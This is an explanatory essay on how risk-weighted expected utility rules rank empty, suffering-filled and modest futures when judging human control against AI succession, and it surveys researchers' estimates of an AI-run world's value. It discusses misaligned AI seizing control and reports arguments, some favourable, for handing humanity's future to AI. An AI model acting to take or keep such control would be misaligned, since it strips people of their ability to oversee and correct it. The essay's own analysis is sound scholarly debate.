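# How the ranking of empty, suffering-filled and modest futures decides rank-dependent verdicts on AI succession

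## The choice between human control and AI succession, and the rule that weights outcomes by rank

AI succession is the lasting transfer of control over the future from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans survive. The alternative is continued human control, in which humans keep deciding where civilisation goes in the long run. Either option could lead to many different futures, so comparing them requires a rule that combines the possible results of each option into a single value. The standard rule multiplies the value of each result by its probability and adds up the products. A rank-dependent rule also uses each result's rank from worst to best, so a cautious person can give bad results more weight than their probabilities alone would. The verdict then depends heavily on which future a person ranks worst.

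### What succession means, and who argues for it

People use "AI succession" for two different prospects. In a handover, humans live on but AI decides. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes people in such a world as kept in comfort in a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose. In a replacement, AIs take the place of humans altogether. A future steered by transformed humans, such as uploaded minds, is not AI succession. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the label can mislead because many technologists who want our species to give way want heirs of this kind and reject autonomous AI heirs.

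Most arguments for replacing humanity with AI are about value. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a New York symposium organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AIs could carry the flame further, and feel kinds of bliss that humans cannot, Faggella thinks we should let them. Google's co-founder Larry Page made a similar point in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for resisting the idea. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, compares AIs to children. In remarks that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, he asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a misbehaving child.

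Handover has other supporters, some of whom sound resigned. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI lab who does not prefer handover but sees no other option once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, and thinks it better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had rejected the idea the week before, and Williams doubts that he meant it.

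Opponents of replacement start from a different view of value. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox piece, argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Teslo objects to handover by asking what role the consent of most of humanity would play, and how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule. But keeping humans in control may require continuing sacrifices. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also dislikes handover, but knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

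### Why irreversibility brings in attitudes to risk

Humans who hand control to systems more capable than themselves cannot count on getting it back, and if those systems replace them, no humans will be left to reclaim it. One argument for judging gambles by their average is that good and bad luck even out over many bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that this argument has somewhat fallen out of favour, and it has very little force for a bet that humanity makes only once. Human control can also lead to a permanent outcome, such as extinction or an unshakeable tyranny. Still, as long as humans hold control they can choose succession later, while succession closes off a return to human control.

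The choice also affects people who did not make it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes the leader of a roped party of eight climbers who reaches a treacherous stretch. Once she starts up it, climbing down is nearly impossible, and if she falls, she takes the whole party with her. The weather is turning, so she has to choose before she can consult anyone. All eight agree on how good the summit would be, how bad an injury would be, and what the odds are, but three would turn back and five would go on because they differ in their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

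This judgment draws on a principle from the philosopher Lara Buchak that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse a risk would be enough to rule that risk out. Pettigrew accepts a weaker version, which gives cautious attitudes extra weight when serious harm is possible.

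AI succession resembles the climb in that a few people may choose for everyone. But the climbers have a safe way down, and it is not clear that humanity has one. If both options carry a risk of catastrophe, advice to be cautious doesn't settle the choice without a judgment about which catastrophe is worse and how likely each one is.

### Five kinds of future

Pettigrew sorts the long-run future into four kinds: long and happy, mediocre, extinct, and long and miserable. Those four value only human pleasure and pain, which leaves no separate place for a world full of AIs. For the choice about succession it helps to have five:

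- A flourishing future is close to the best achievable. Pettigrew's long happy future is an example: about ten billion people at any time for a billion years, nearly all of them living with extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment.
- A modest future is a human future that is good but far below the best achievable. Humanity might last a long time with a mixture of happy and miserable lives, or last a shorter time and do better.
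- An AI-populated world is full of AIs that may have welfare, meaning that their lives may go well or badly for them. Its total value may be positive, zero or negative, and philosophers dispute which.
- An empty world contains no beings whose lives have value or disvalue. Human extinction with no successors could produce one. So could a busy, expanding civilisation run by AIs that feel nothing.
- A suffering world contains suffering on an astronomical scale and is worse than an empty one.

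Most of these kinds of future could follow from either human control or AI succession. In Pettigrew's example of the long miserable future, a small oligarchy enslaves almost everyone, so humans are still in control. A handover to a benevolent AI might leave humans flourishing. The two options therefore differ mainly in how likely they make each kind of future.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists start by giving each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good it is. The expected utility (EU) of an option is the average of those numbers, with each one weighted by its probability:

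$$EU = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

Under expected utility theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest EU.

An average does not show how widely outcomes are spread. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give three bets that all have an expected utility of 4.5, apart from a little rounding in the last. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. The amounts are in units of utility, so they already account for any diminishing value of larger winnings. A person who maximises expected utility must be indifferent between the three bets, but almost nobody is.

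### Risk-weighted expected utility, step by step

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is Buchak's rank-dependent rule. It keeps the utilities and probabilities of expected utility (EU) and adds a risk function $r$, which transforms probabilities. The function increases from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. A common choice is the power function $r(x)=x^k$, where the exponent $k$ sets the steepness. When $k=1$, REU is the same as EU. When $k=2$, a one-half chance of getting at least a given utility counts as one quarter.

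To find the REU of an option:

1. Put its possible outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of getting at least that much and the probability of getting more than that.
3. Apply $r$ to both probabilities.
4. Subtract the result for "more than" from the result for "at least". The difference is the outcome's weight.
5. Multiply each utility by its weight and add everything up.

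As a formula:

$$REU = \sum_i \big[\,r(P(\text{at least } u_i)) - r(P(\text{more than } u_i))\,\big]\,u_i$$

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies the rule to someone choosing between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The stable job has utility 4 for certain. The start-up has four possible results, weighted as follows when $k=2$.

| Start-up result | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this | Weight with k = 2 |
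|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Moderate success | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55 |
| Great success | 6 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.09 − 0.0001 = 0.0899 |
| Amazing success | 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly above the stable job's, but its REU is 3.10, well below the stable job's. With $r(x)=x^{0.5}$, which suits a person who likes risk, the start-up's REU is 4.88.

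The column of weights reflects rank. Failure has a probability of 0.20 but a weight of 0.36, because it is the worst outcome. If the best outcome had a probability of 0.20, its weight would be $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The same probability therefore counts nine times as much at the bottom of the order as at the top, which is why it matters so much which future holds the bottom rank, meaning the worst outcome an option might produce. An option's value does not jump when two of its outcomes swap ranks, because they are equally good at that point. But once an outcome has become the worst, any further decline in its value is multiplied by the larger weight of the bottom rank.

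There is a second way to write the rule, and it is often easier to use. Start from the worst value, which the option guarantees. Then add each successive improvement, multiplied by $r$ of the chance of getting at least that much:

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P(\text{at least } u_i))\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

For the start-up, this is $1 + 0.64\times3 + 0.09\times2 + 0.0001\times1$, which is 3.10 again. The two formulas always agree. In the sum of weights, $r(P(\text{at least } u_i))$ appears twice, once multiplied by $u_i$ and once by $-u_{i-1}$, so collecting the terms multiplies it by the improvement $u_i-u_{i-1}$. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, illustrates the equivalence with a staircase-shaped area that you can cut into vertical or horizontal strips.

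If $r$ is convex, meaning that it curves upward like $x^2$, a benefit counts for proportionally less the less likely it is. Buchak calls a person with such a function "risk-avoidant", which means the same as "risk-averse". A larger $k$ means more risk aversion.

Easwaran points out two properties that hold for every risk function of this kind. First, multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which option has the higher REU. Second, the rule respects stochastic dominance, which means that if one option gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level, it has the higher REU. A risk-averse person who follows the rule therefore gives up some upside only in exchange for protection against the downside.

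### The birdwatcher

Pettigrew's example has only two possible outcomes, which makes the effect of $k$ easy to see. Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species she sees. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

With one unit of utility per species, Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 50 and Shapwick Heath has 49, so a person who maximises expected utility goes to Leighton Moss. For REU, start from the worst value. At Shapwick Heath that is 49, and no improvement is possible. At Leighton Moss it is 0, with an improvement of 100 that has a one-half chance:

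$$REU(\text{Leighton Moss}) = 0 + r(0.5)\times100 = 100\times0.5^k$$

Shapwick Heath wins when $100\times0.5^k$ is less than 49. Taking logarithms,

$$k > \frac{\ln 0.49}{\ln 0.5} \approx 1.03$$

The value 1.03 is a flip point, the value of an input at which the two options tie. It is low because the expected utilities were almost equal, so slight caution is enough to change the choice. If Shapwick Heath offered only 40 species, $k$ would have to exceed about 1.32 for a person to prefer it, and for 30 species about 1.74. A person with $k=1.5$ values the trip to Leighton Moss at about 35 species, and a person with $k=2$ values it at 25.

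It is hard to accuse Sheila of a mistake if she picks the sure 49 birds. She understands the odds and remembers how much she would enjoy the hundredth bird, but she cares more than an expected-utility maximiser does about the outcome where she sees no birds.

### Where the rule comes from

The economist John Quiggin published the formula in 1982, under the name "anticipated utility", to describe how people actually choose. Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) uses the same formula to make a claim about how people may rationally choose. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities do not settle how to pursue one's ends under uncertainty, because a person must also decide how much a chance of something better is worth compared with a guaranteed minimum.

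Much of the motivation comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

| | Cautious ticket | Bold ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Long-odds choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Sure-thing choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |

Most people take the bold ticket at long odds and the cautious ticket when it is a sure thing. No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. If winning nothing has utility 0, choosing the bold ticket at long odds requires $0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$. Choosing the cautious ticket when it is a sure thing requires $u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.89\,u(\$1\text{m}) + 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})$, which simplifies to $0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})$ and contradicts the first inequality.

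Under REU they do not. Suppose utility equals money in millions, and $k=2.3$. At long odds the bold ticket is worth about 0.025 and the cautious one about 0.006. In the sure-thing choice the bold ticket is worth about 0.997 and the certain million is worth 1. The common choice has the higher value in both cases because the 1% chance of winning nothing matters more in the sure-thing choice. There it creates a new worst outcome, with a weight of about 0.023, more than twice its probability. At long odds, winning nothing is already the most likely result of either ticket, and one more percentage point of it makes little difference.

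Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, lists three responses to the Allais choices. One can reject expected utility theory, as Buchak does, call the common choices irrational, or save the theory by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after passing up a sure million becomes "nothing, plus regret". Critics of REU raise serious objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they worry that people who follow such theories may make plans they will not stick to and may turn down free information. Still, the Allais choices show that a very common pattern of caution can be described consistently, and that expected utility theory cannot accommodate it unless someone redescribes the outcomes.

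### Risk aversion and diminishing value

Economists traditionally attribute caution to diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra dollar, or bird, adds less utility than the one before. This explanation is easy to confuse with a convex $r$ because the two can produce identical choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates two reasons for preferring a sure thing with two coffee drinkers, both of whom would rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but won't gamble away a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is very large. Similarly, a second birdwatcher might get pleasure that grows only as the square root of the number of species. For this person, Shapwick Heath has a utility of 7 and Leighton Moss an expected utility of 5, so they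 prefer the sure 49 species without being risk-averse in Buchak's sense. Sheila makes the same trip because she is risk-averse in that sense.

Curving the utility function cannot reproduce all the effects of a convex $r$. It cannot produce the Allais choices, because the contradiction above holds for any utilities. It also has odd consequences when the stakes grow. The encyclopedia cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin about an expected-utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110. Such a person must also turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any amount of money, however large.

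When the options are whole futures instead of birds, the difference is between ethics and attitude to risk. The utility function determines whether a world with twice as many happy lives is twice as good, while $r$ determines how far a chance of that world makes up for a chance of a terrible one. Pettigrew keeps the two separate by having each year of human life at the highest level of pleasure add one unit of utility, with the billionth such year adding as much as the first. A person can accept that scale, agree with an expected-utility maximiser about how likely every future is, and still choose differently because of $k$.

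## What an AI-run world might be worth, and how its uncertainty enters the ranking

A rank-dependent rule needs a utility for every future before it can rank them. Pettigrew's scale counts years of human pleasure, so it gives no way to value a world that AIs run for their own ends. People who have tried to value such a world disagree about whether it would be better than an empty one, so the empty world is the useful comparison, and its utility is set at 0 from here on.

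Most of these people are considering misaligned AI, which has goals its makers didn't intend and takes control without permission. A few consider AIs that humans deliberately put in charge. Some of the disagreement comes from this difference.

### Worthless, because nothing in it feels anything

In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine the night sky ten thousand years from now. In their scenario, machines have enclosed every star within ten thousand light years to harvest its energy, "and nobody and nothing is happy about this".

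Their reason is efficiency. Deep Blue, the chess computer, chose moves by estimating its chances of winning, and feeling pleasure and pain would not have improved its play. Yudkowsky and Soares think human pleasure and pain are old signals to repeat or avoid an action, to which deliberation was later added, and that the most efficient decision-maker would not work that way. If they are right, feelings will be common in the far future only if something powerful wants them there. Even an AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if being conscious served none of its goals.

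They offer this as a guess. Pressed for a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at well under 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still. Even an AI that valued happiness might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain able to feel pleasure. They would regard that as a tragedy compared with what could have been, but anyone who thinks simple pleasure is worth something would still rank that world above an empty one.

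Soares has said elsewhere that he is about 90% confident that if you produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. To show that power doesn't require experience, he describes a time machine that performs random actions and resets the world until a chosen result occurs. It could overcome almost any obstacle without thinking. The example shows that unconscious power is conceivable, but real AIs can't rerun history and have to reach their goals by thinking, so it gives little evidence about whether that thinking would come with feelings.

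### Valuable on its own terms

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects consciousness to arise fairly easily in sophisticated minds. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Barnett argues that if consciousness evolved twice in such different bodies, it is probably not a rare accident, and AIs that learn to act in a complicated world may acquire it too.

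He also doesn't think strange goals would make an AI civilisation worthless. A human's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but getting the watch still pleases the person who wanted it. Similarly, a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might be full of satisfied AIs.

Barnett also doubts that human control would do much better than AI control by utilitarian standards. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings for those beings' sake. Humans breed animals mostly to eat them, and would spend most of any new wealth on themselves and their families. So whether the AI workers in a human-run future were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious AIs worked more cheaply, as it would in an AI-run future. He concludes that for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, making AIs share human preferences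 is plausibly about neutral. He still thinks human extinction would be very bad, because everyone alive at the time would die.

So Barnett and Soares disagree mainly about whether experience comes with capability. The octopus is some evidence that it does, but octopuses and humans both have nervous systems shaped by natural selection, and software trained on text has a very different history. People also disagree about value, and no discovery about AI would settle that disagreement. Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences even when nobody feels the satisfaction. For them, the silent civilisation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe could be worth a great deal.

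Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs would make good successors. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble's expected utility is 90, so a successor of known value must be worth more than 90 to be preferred on expected utility. At $k=2$ the gamble's REU is $0.9^2\times100=81$, so a more cautious person can accept a worse successor, because refusing it means risking extinction.

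Christiano's main argument for accepting some unaligned AIs is the golden rule. We would not want aliens to treat our civilisation as worthless, and we might be in the same position toward an unaligned AI as they would be toward us. He finds this most convincing for an AI that came from something like simulated evolution and was therefore as likely to be decent as we were.

Christiano is much warier of the AIs that companies might actually build. He thinks comparing AI to a corporation is just as good as the familiar comparison to our children, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also warns against confusing whether an AI can be harmed with whether it would be good if that AI got its way. The workers in a PepsiCo universe might deserve kindness even if the company's plans for the galaxies were worthless.

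He guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it. He said further thought could change that figure to 0% or to more than 90%. He still strongly prefers aligned AI because it leaves humans time to think before making an irreversible choice.

### Worth a fraction of the human future, or far more than it

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, starts from what he would value after careful reflection. If the universe's resources were worth 1 under his own control, he guesses they would be worth about two-thirds under human control and about one-ninth under AI control. An AI-run world would then have about a sixth of the value of a human-run one, though he has very little confidence in these numbers.

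Greenblatt expects people who care about distant galaxies to be unusually reflective, and thinks that on reflection many of them would want much the same things he wants. There is less reason to expect this of an AI that has seized power. Its makers presumably tried to give it values that would have stopped it from doing so, and their failure is evidence that its other values also differ from what they intended.

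He also distinguishes two senses of "empty". He thinks misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than a future in which no civilisation from Earth spreads through space, because aliens might then use the resources there. But he thinks it is considerably better than a future in which nobody ever uses them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, likewise warn that the universe may not stay empty after humans die out. Extinction therefore leaves the universe strictly empty only if nobody else settles it.

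Bentham's Bulldog (2026) reaches the opposite ranking in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which distinguishes three kinds of world. In an optimal world, someone has optimised everything for the right values. In a compromise world, the aim is a bargain among reasonable moral theories, and in an unguided world there is no such aim. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise. An unguided world, which they expect if humans do not hand over, would then have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

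The proposal reflects a low opinion of how people use power. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans rarely ask what would be best and often keep doing things they already believe are wrong. An AI could be wiser and more virtuous, and could change its mind in response to a good argument. But the proposal applies only to AIs that have shown no hidden motives, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences without locking in their current values, and have handled smaller decisions well.

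Greenblatt's one-ninth applies to AIs that took power, so the two estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. A person evaluating succession needs to assign a probability to each kind of AI. The optimistic ranking also depends on reflective AIs finding the right moral answers, and nobody can yet check an answer that philosophers have not agreed on.

### At risk of vast suffering

An AI-run world could contain enormous suffering even if nobody in it was cruel. A superintelligence might build large numbers of workers, whether robots or programs, to carry out its plans. Pain is one way to steer behaviour, and it is widespread among evolved animals. If pain were efficient in artificial workers too, a superintelligence indifferent to suffering would have no reason to leave it out. Factory farming is a precedent, since, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz note, people developed it because they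 wanted meat, and the harm to animals was a side effect.

According to *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions on minds that run on computers, such minds could come to vastly outnumber humans, and one of them might live through many lifetimes in a few hours. It cites a warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering could quickly come to far exceed the suffering that already exists.

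This worry and Barnett's optimism both depend on AIs becoming conscious easily. If they do, there may be many satisfied paperclip-makers, but also many miserable workers. Both prospects become less likely if, as *If Anyone Builds It* argues, an efficient mind would not run on pleasure and pain. Evidence for AI consciousness therefore spreads the possible values of an AI-run world in both directions.

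The best argument that the good side outweighs the bad starts from what powerful agents want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to value some things that we value or are neutral about, because it would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we consider bad. These agents would have the power to get what they wanted, so the expected value of their future would be positive on many views that count only welfare. The argument is much weaker for the side effects of pursuing their aims, such as the suffering of workers, than for the aims themselves.

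Greenblatt's partial answer is that incidental suffering would probably be far less intense than happiness deliberately maximised with the same amount of computing. But he allows that the worst experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good. A critic who gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics replied that the expected value of a universe under misaligned AI is probably negative.

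### Numbers on a common scale

Soares and Rob Bensinger put these possibilities on a single scale, where an empty universe marks the line between acceptable and dystopian outcomes. Soares then gave rough odds for a future in which humans never build superintelligence, first assuming no outside interference and then allowing for aliens or alien-built AI that might take over. The table converts his odds to percentages, and its last column gives a reader's estimate for misaligned superintelligence.

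| Outcome | Meaning | Humans, undisturbed | Humans, with possible alien takeover | Misaligned superintelligence (a reader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the achievable value | 14% | 3% | – |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as glorious human civilisations everywhere | 68% | 15% | – |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% | – |
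| Conscious Meh | Below Pretty Good, no worse than an empty universe, with much experience | 7% | 15% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no experience | 7% | 42% | 60% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% | 30% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0 | – |

Soares calls his numbers unstable and off the cuff. He was highly confident that misaligned superintelligence would lead to Unconscious Meh, and the reader gave Weak Dystopia 30% in protest at that confidence. The reader worried that people train AI on goals close to, but not the same as, human values, such as predicting what humans will do. An AI that pursued such a goal to the limit might fill its world with human-like minds in terrible conditions. The counterargument is that a conscious mind requires a very specific design, and far more arrangements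 of matter would satisfy such a goal without a conscious mind than with one.

Caution makes this disagreement more important. At $k=2$, a 30% chance of the worst outcome has a weight of $1-0.7^2=0.51$, while a 10% chance of the best has a weight of $0.1^2=0.01$. Suppose Unconscious Meh is worth 0. On the reader's probabilities, an expected-utility maximiser prefers the AI-run world to an empty one if its good outcome is more than three times as good as its bad outcome is bad. For a person with $k=2$, it has to be more than 51 times as good.

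Rounding can also hide a small probability that matters. In Soares's tables, "about 0" means less than 0.5%. At $k=2$, a 0.5% chance of the worst outcome has a weight of almost 1%, which could decide the verdict if that outcome is about as bad as physically possible.

Experts are more hopeful about AI welfare, at least in the near term. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to rate the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one exists, assuming it arrives by 2040 and comes from machine learning. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5.0 and the mean was 4.4, and 20% of the experts expected a negative balance.

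That 20% is a share of experts and should not go into the formula as a probability. An expert who answered 5 might still see a large chance of disaster. The question also covered only a decade and did not assume that AIs were in charge. A seven-point scale also cannot show how bad the bad cases are relative to how good the good ones are. The survey gives some support to a positive average, but a risk-averse person also needs to know the spread.

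### One world with two ranks

Suppose an AI-populated world is worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Its mean value is $0.6\times100-0.4\times100=20$. A person who treats this world as a single outcome worth 20 ranks it above an empty world worth 0, whatever the value of $k$.

But no possible world in this example is worth 20. One possible world is much better than an empty one and the other is much worse. If a person with $k=2$ enters them separately, the calculation starts from −100 and adds an improvement of 200 that has a 0.6 chance:

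$$REU = -100 + 0.6^2\times200 = -28$$

The AI-populated world now ranks below an empty one. With exponent $k$, its REU is $-100+200\times0.6^k$, which equals the empty world's value of 0 when $k=\ln 0.5/\ln 0.6\approx1.36$. Anyone more cautious than this, with a larger $k$, prefers the empty world.

The AI-populated world therefore has no definite rank until its value is settled. If the other outcomes lie between −100 and +100, its good version ranks highest and its bad version ranks lowest, with the empty world somewhere in between.

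For any strictly convex risk function, replacing an outcome with a spread of outcomes that has the same mean lowers an option's REU, so averaging over the spread raises it. A person who averages over the possible values of an AI-run world but separates good human futures from bad ones therefore biases the comparison towards succession. Averaging over the human futures and separating the AI-run ones would bias it towards human control.

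### Which uncertainties to split

If averaging were always allowed, a person could average over every outcome of an option, enter the result as a certainty, and get back the expected utility, so REU would make no difference. Anyone who uses REU therefore has to stop averaging somewhere. The natural requirement is that an outcome should settle everything the person cares about. The splitting can stop there, because dividing an outcome into parts with equal value changes nothing.

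Ordinary facts about the future, such as what the AIs want, how many of them there are, and whether they steer their workers with pain, clearly call for splitting. A world with that pain and a world without it are different futures with different victims, and Buchak's rule is meant to let a person be extra cautious about the worse one.

Consciousness looks like a fact of the same kind, although nobody knows how to test for it. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the AIs are conscious. If they are, the world is worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, as before. If not, it is worth 0. At $k=2$, a person gets four different answers depending on what they split.

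| Uncertainty split | Outcomes entered | REU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 for certain | 10 |
| Whether the AIs are conscious | 20 or 0, each with probability 0.5 | 5 |
| Whether conscious lives go well | 50 with probability 0.6, −50 with probability 0.4 | −14 |
| Both | 100 with probability 0.3, 0 with 0.5, −100 with 0.2 | −27 |

Splitting only by consciousness leaves the AI-run world above an empty one, because the suffering is averaged with the good lives to give 20. Separating the good lives from the bad ones puts it below the empty world.

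The full split also implies that a person with $k=2$ who became more confident that the AIs were conscious would usually think worse of the AI-populated world, even though its expected value had gone up. If $c$ is the probability that the AIs are conscious, the expected value is $20c$. The REU is $52c^2-80c$, which is negative for every $c$ above 0 and lowest, at about −31, when $c$ is about 0.77.

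Consciousness may be impossible to verify, but that matters little here, because if the AIs suffer, they suffer whether or not anyone finds out. The harder problem is that some of the uncertainty may be about values. Soares, for example, is unsure that having experiences is what makes a being matter morally. Two people could agree on everything that happens inside an AI and still disagree about whether it matters morally.

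### Caution about which moral theory is right

Moral uncertainty remains even when every fact is known. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics. Totalists want the greatest sum of welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra happy life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a threshold called the critical level. If the best way to get a large sum is to create enormous numbers of barely happy minds, a critical-level theorist could think the totalist's ideal world is worse than an empty one. So someone unsure which theory is right could know exactly what an AI-run world would contain and still not know whether it would be better or worse than an empty world.

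The usual proposal is to choose the option with the highest average choice-worthiness across moral theories, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory. An option's choice-worthiness under a theory is how strongly that theory favours choosing it. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends this method for theories that measure value on comparable scales, but admits that many people had treated it as the default without much positive argument. A person could average across moral theories and apply the risk function only to uncertainty about facts. If the 60–40 split above came entirely from moral uncertainty, the AI-populated world would then be worth 20 and beat an empty one. Applying the risk function to the moral theories as well gives −28.

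#### The case for caution

One argument is consistency. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that maximising expected choice-worthiness treats moral uncertainty the way expected value theory treats uncertainty about facts. If that parallel is the reason for averaging under moral uncertainty, it gives no reason to someone who has given up averaging under factual uncertainty. Someone who turns down a 40% chance of disaster because they care about the worst case needs to explain why it is all right to accept a 40% chance that the expected result is morally a disaster.

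The unclear status of consciousness makes the explanation harder to find. If "do these AIs count?" is partly a factual question and partly a moral one, a person who separates factual possibilities but averages over moral ones has to decide how much of the uncertainty to treat each way. The example with $c$ shows how much can depend on that decision.

Caution also offers some protection against fanaticism, which Baker describes as letting very improbable possibilities dominate a decision. Suppose a person gives 0.1% credence to a theory on which an AI-run world is worth +1,000,000, and on every other theory it is worth 0. Averaging gives it a value of 1,000, while the cautious rule with $k=2$ gives it a value of 1. But caution protects only against improbable good outcomes, and it gives improbable bad ones more weight than averaging does. If the improbable theory gives −1,000,000 instead,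 averaging gives −1,000 and the cautious rule gives −1,999.

#### The case against

The most serious objection is that a cautious rule requires more comparability between moral theories than averaging does. A person who averages must know how a difference of 100 on one theory compares with a difference of 100 on another. A cautious rule also ranks outcomes across theories, so a person who uses it must know how the theories' levels of value compare as well.

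In one example, the AI-populated world is worth 100 on theory A, which has credence 0.6, and −100 on theory B, which has credence 0.4. The empty world is worth 0 on both. Adding 200 to both of theory B's values raises the AI-populated world to 100 and the empty world to 200, so the empty world is still better by 100 on that theory. The AI-populated world's average also stays 20 higher, at 20 against 0 before the change and 100 against 80 after it. With $k=2$, however, the change reverses the verdict. Before it, the empty world wins with 0 against −28. After it, the AI-populated world wins because it is worth 100 on both theories, while the empty world gets $0.4^2\times200=32$.

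Giving an empty world the value 0 on every theory removes the ambiguity, and it is a natural choice when the question is whether a world is better than nothing. But it is an assumption about how values compare across moral theories, and it doesn't follow from either theory.

Caution may also be counted twice. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* includes cases in which the competing moral views differ only in risk aversion. If a moral view already discounts risky options, applying a risk function across the views discounts them again. It is also unclear which exponent to use when the exponent is uncertain. Suppose the uncertainty about the AI-populated world is factual, and a person gives equal credence to $k=1$, on which that world is worth 20, and $k=2$, on which it is worth −28. Averaging the two values gives −4, while applying $k=2$ across them gives −16. With averaging, the person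 needs more than about 58% confidence in $k=1$ for the AI-populated world to beat an empty one.

Buchak argues that a rational person may choose how cautiously to pursue their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* separates the moral assessment of an act from the rational assessment. It doesn't follow from Buchak's argument that every such choice is morally permissible when billions of others bear the result, or that the same exponent should apply to uncertainty about facts and about moral theories.

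These objections show that the result of the cautious method depends on more assumptions, especially about where each theory places an empty world, but they don't show that averaging over moral theories is right. So it makes sense to separate facts and consciousness, and then to calculate moral uncertainty with both methods. If the methods give different verdicts on AI succession, the person's attitude to moral risk is determining the verdict, and they should defend it on that basis.

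Anyone who splits the value of an AI-run world by moral theory has to do the same for a human-run world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which something like today's civilisation spreads through space, along with its farmed and wild animals. When they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, the future came out positive, because happy humans dominated the total. When they used the square root of that number, small wild animals counted for more and the future came out negative. A cautious person can therefore rank a human-run world below an empty one too.

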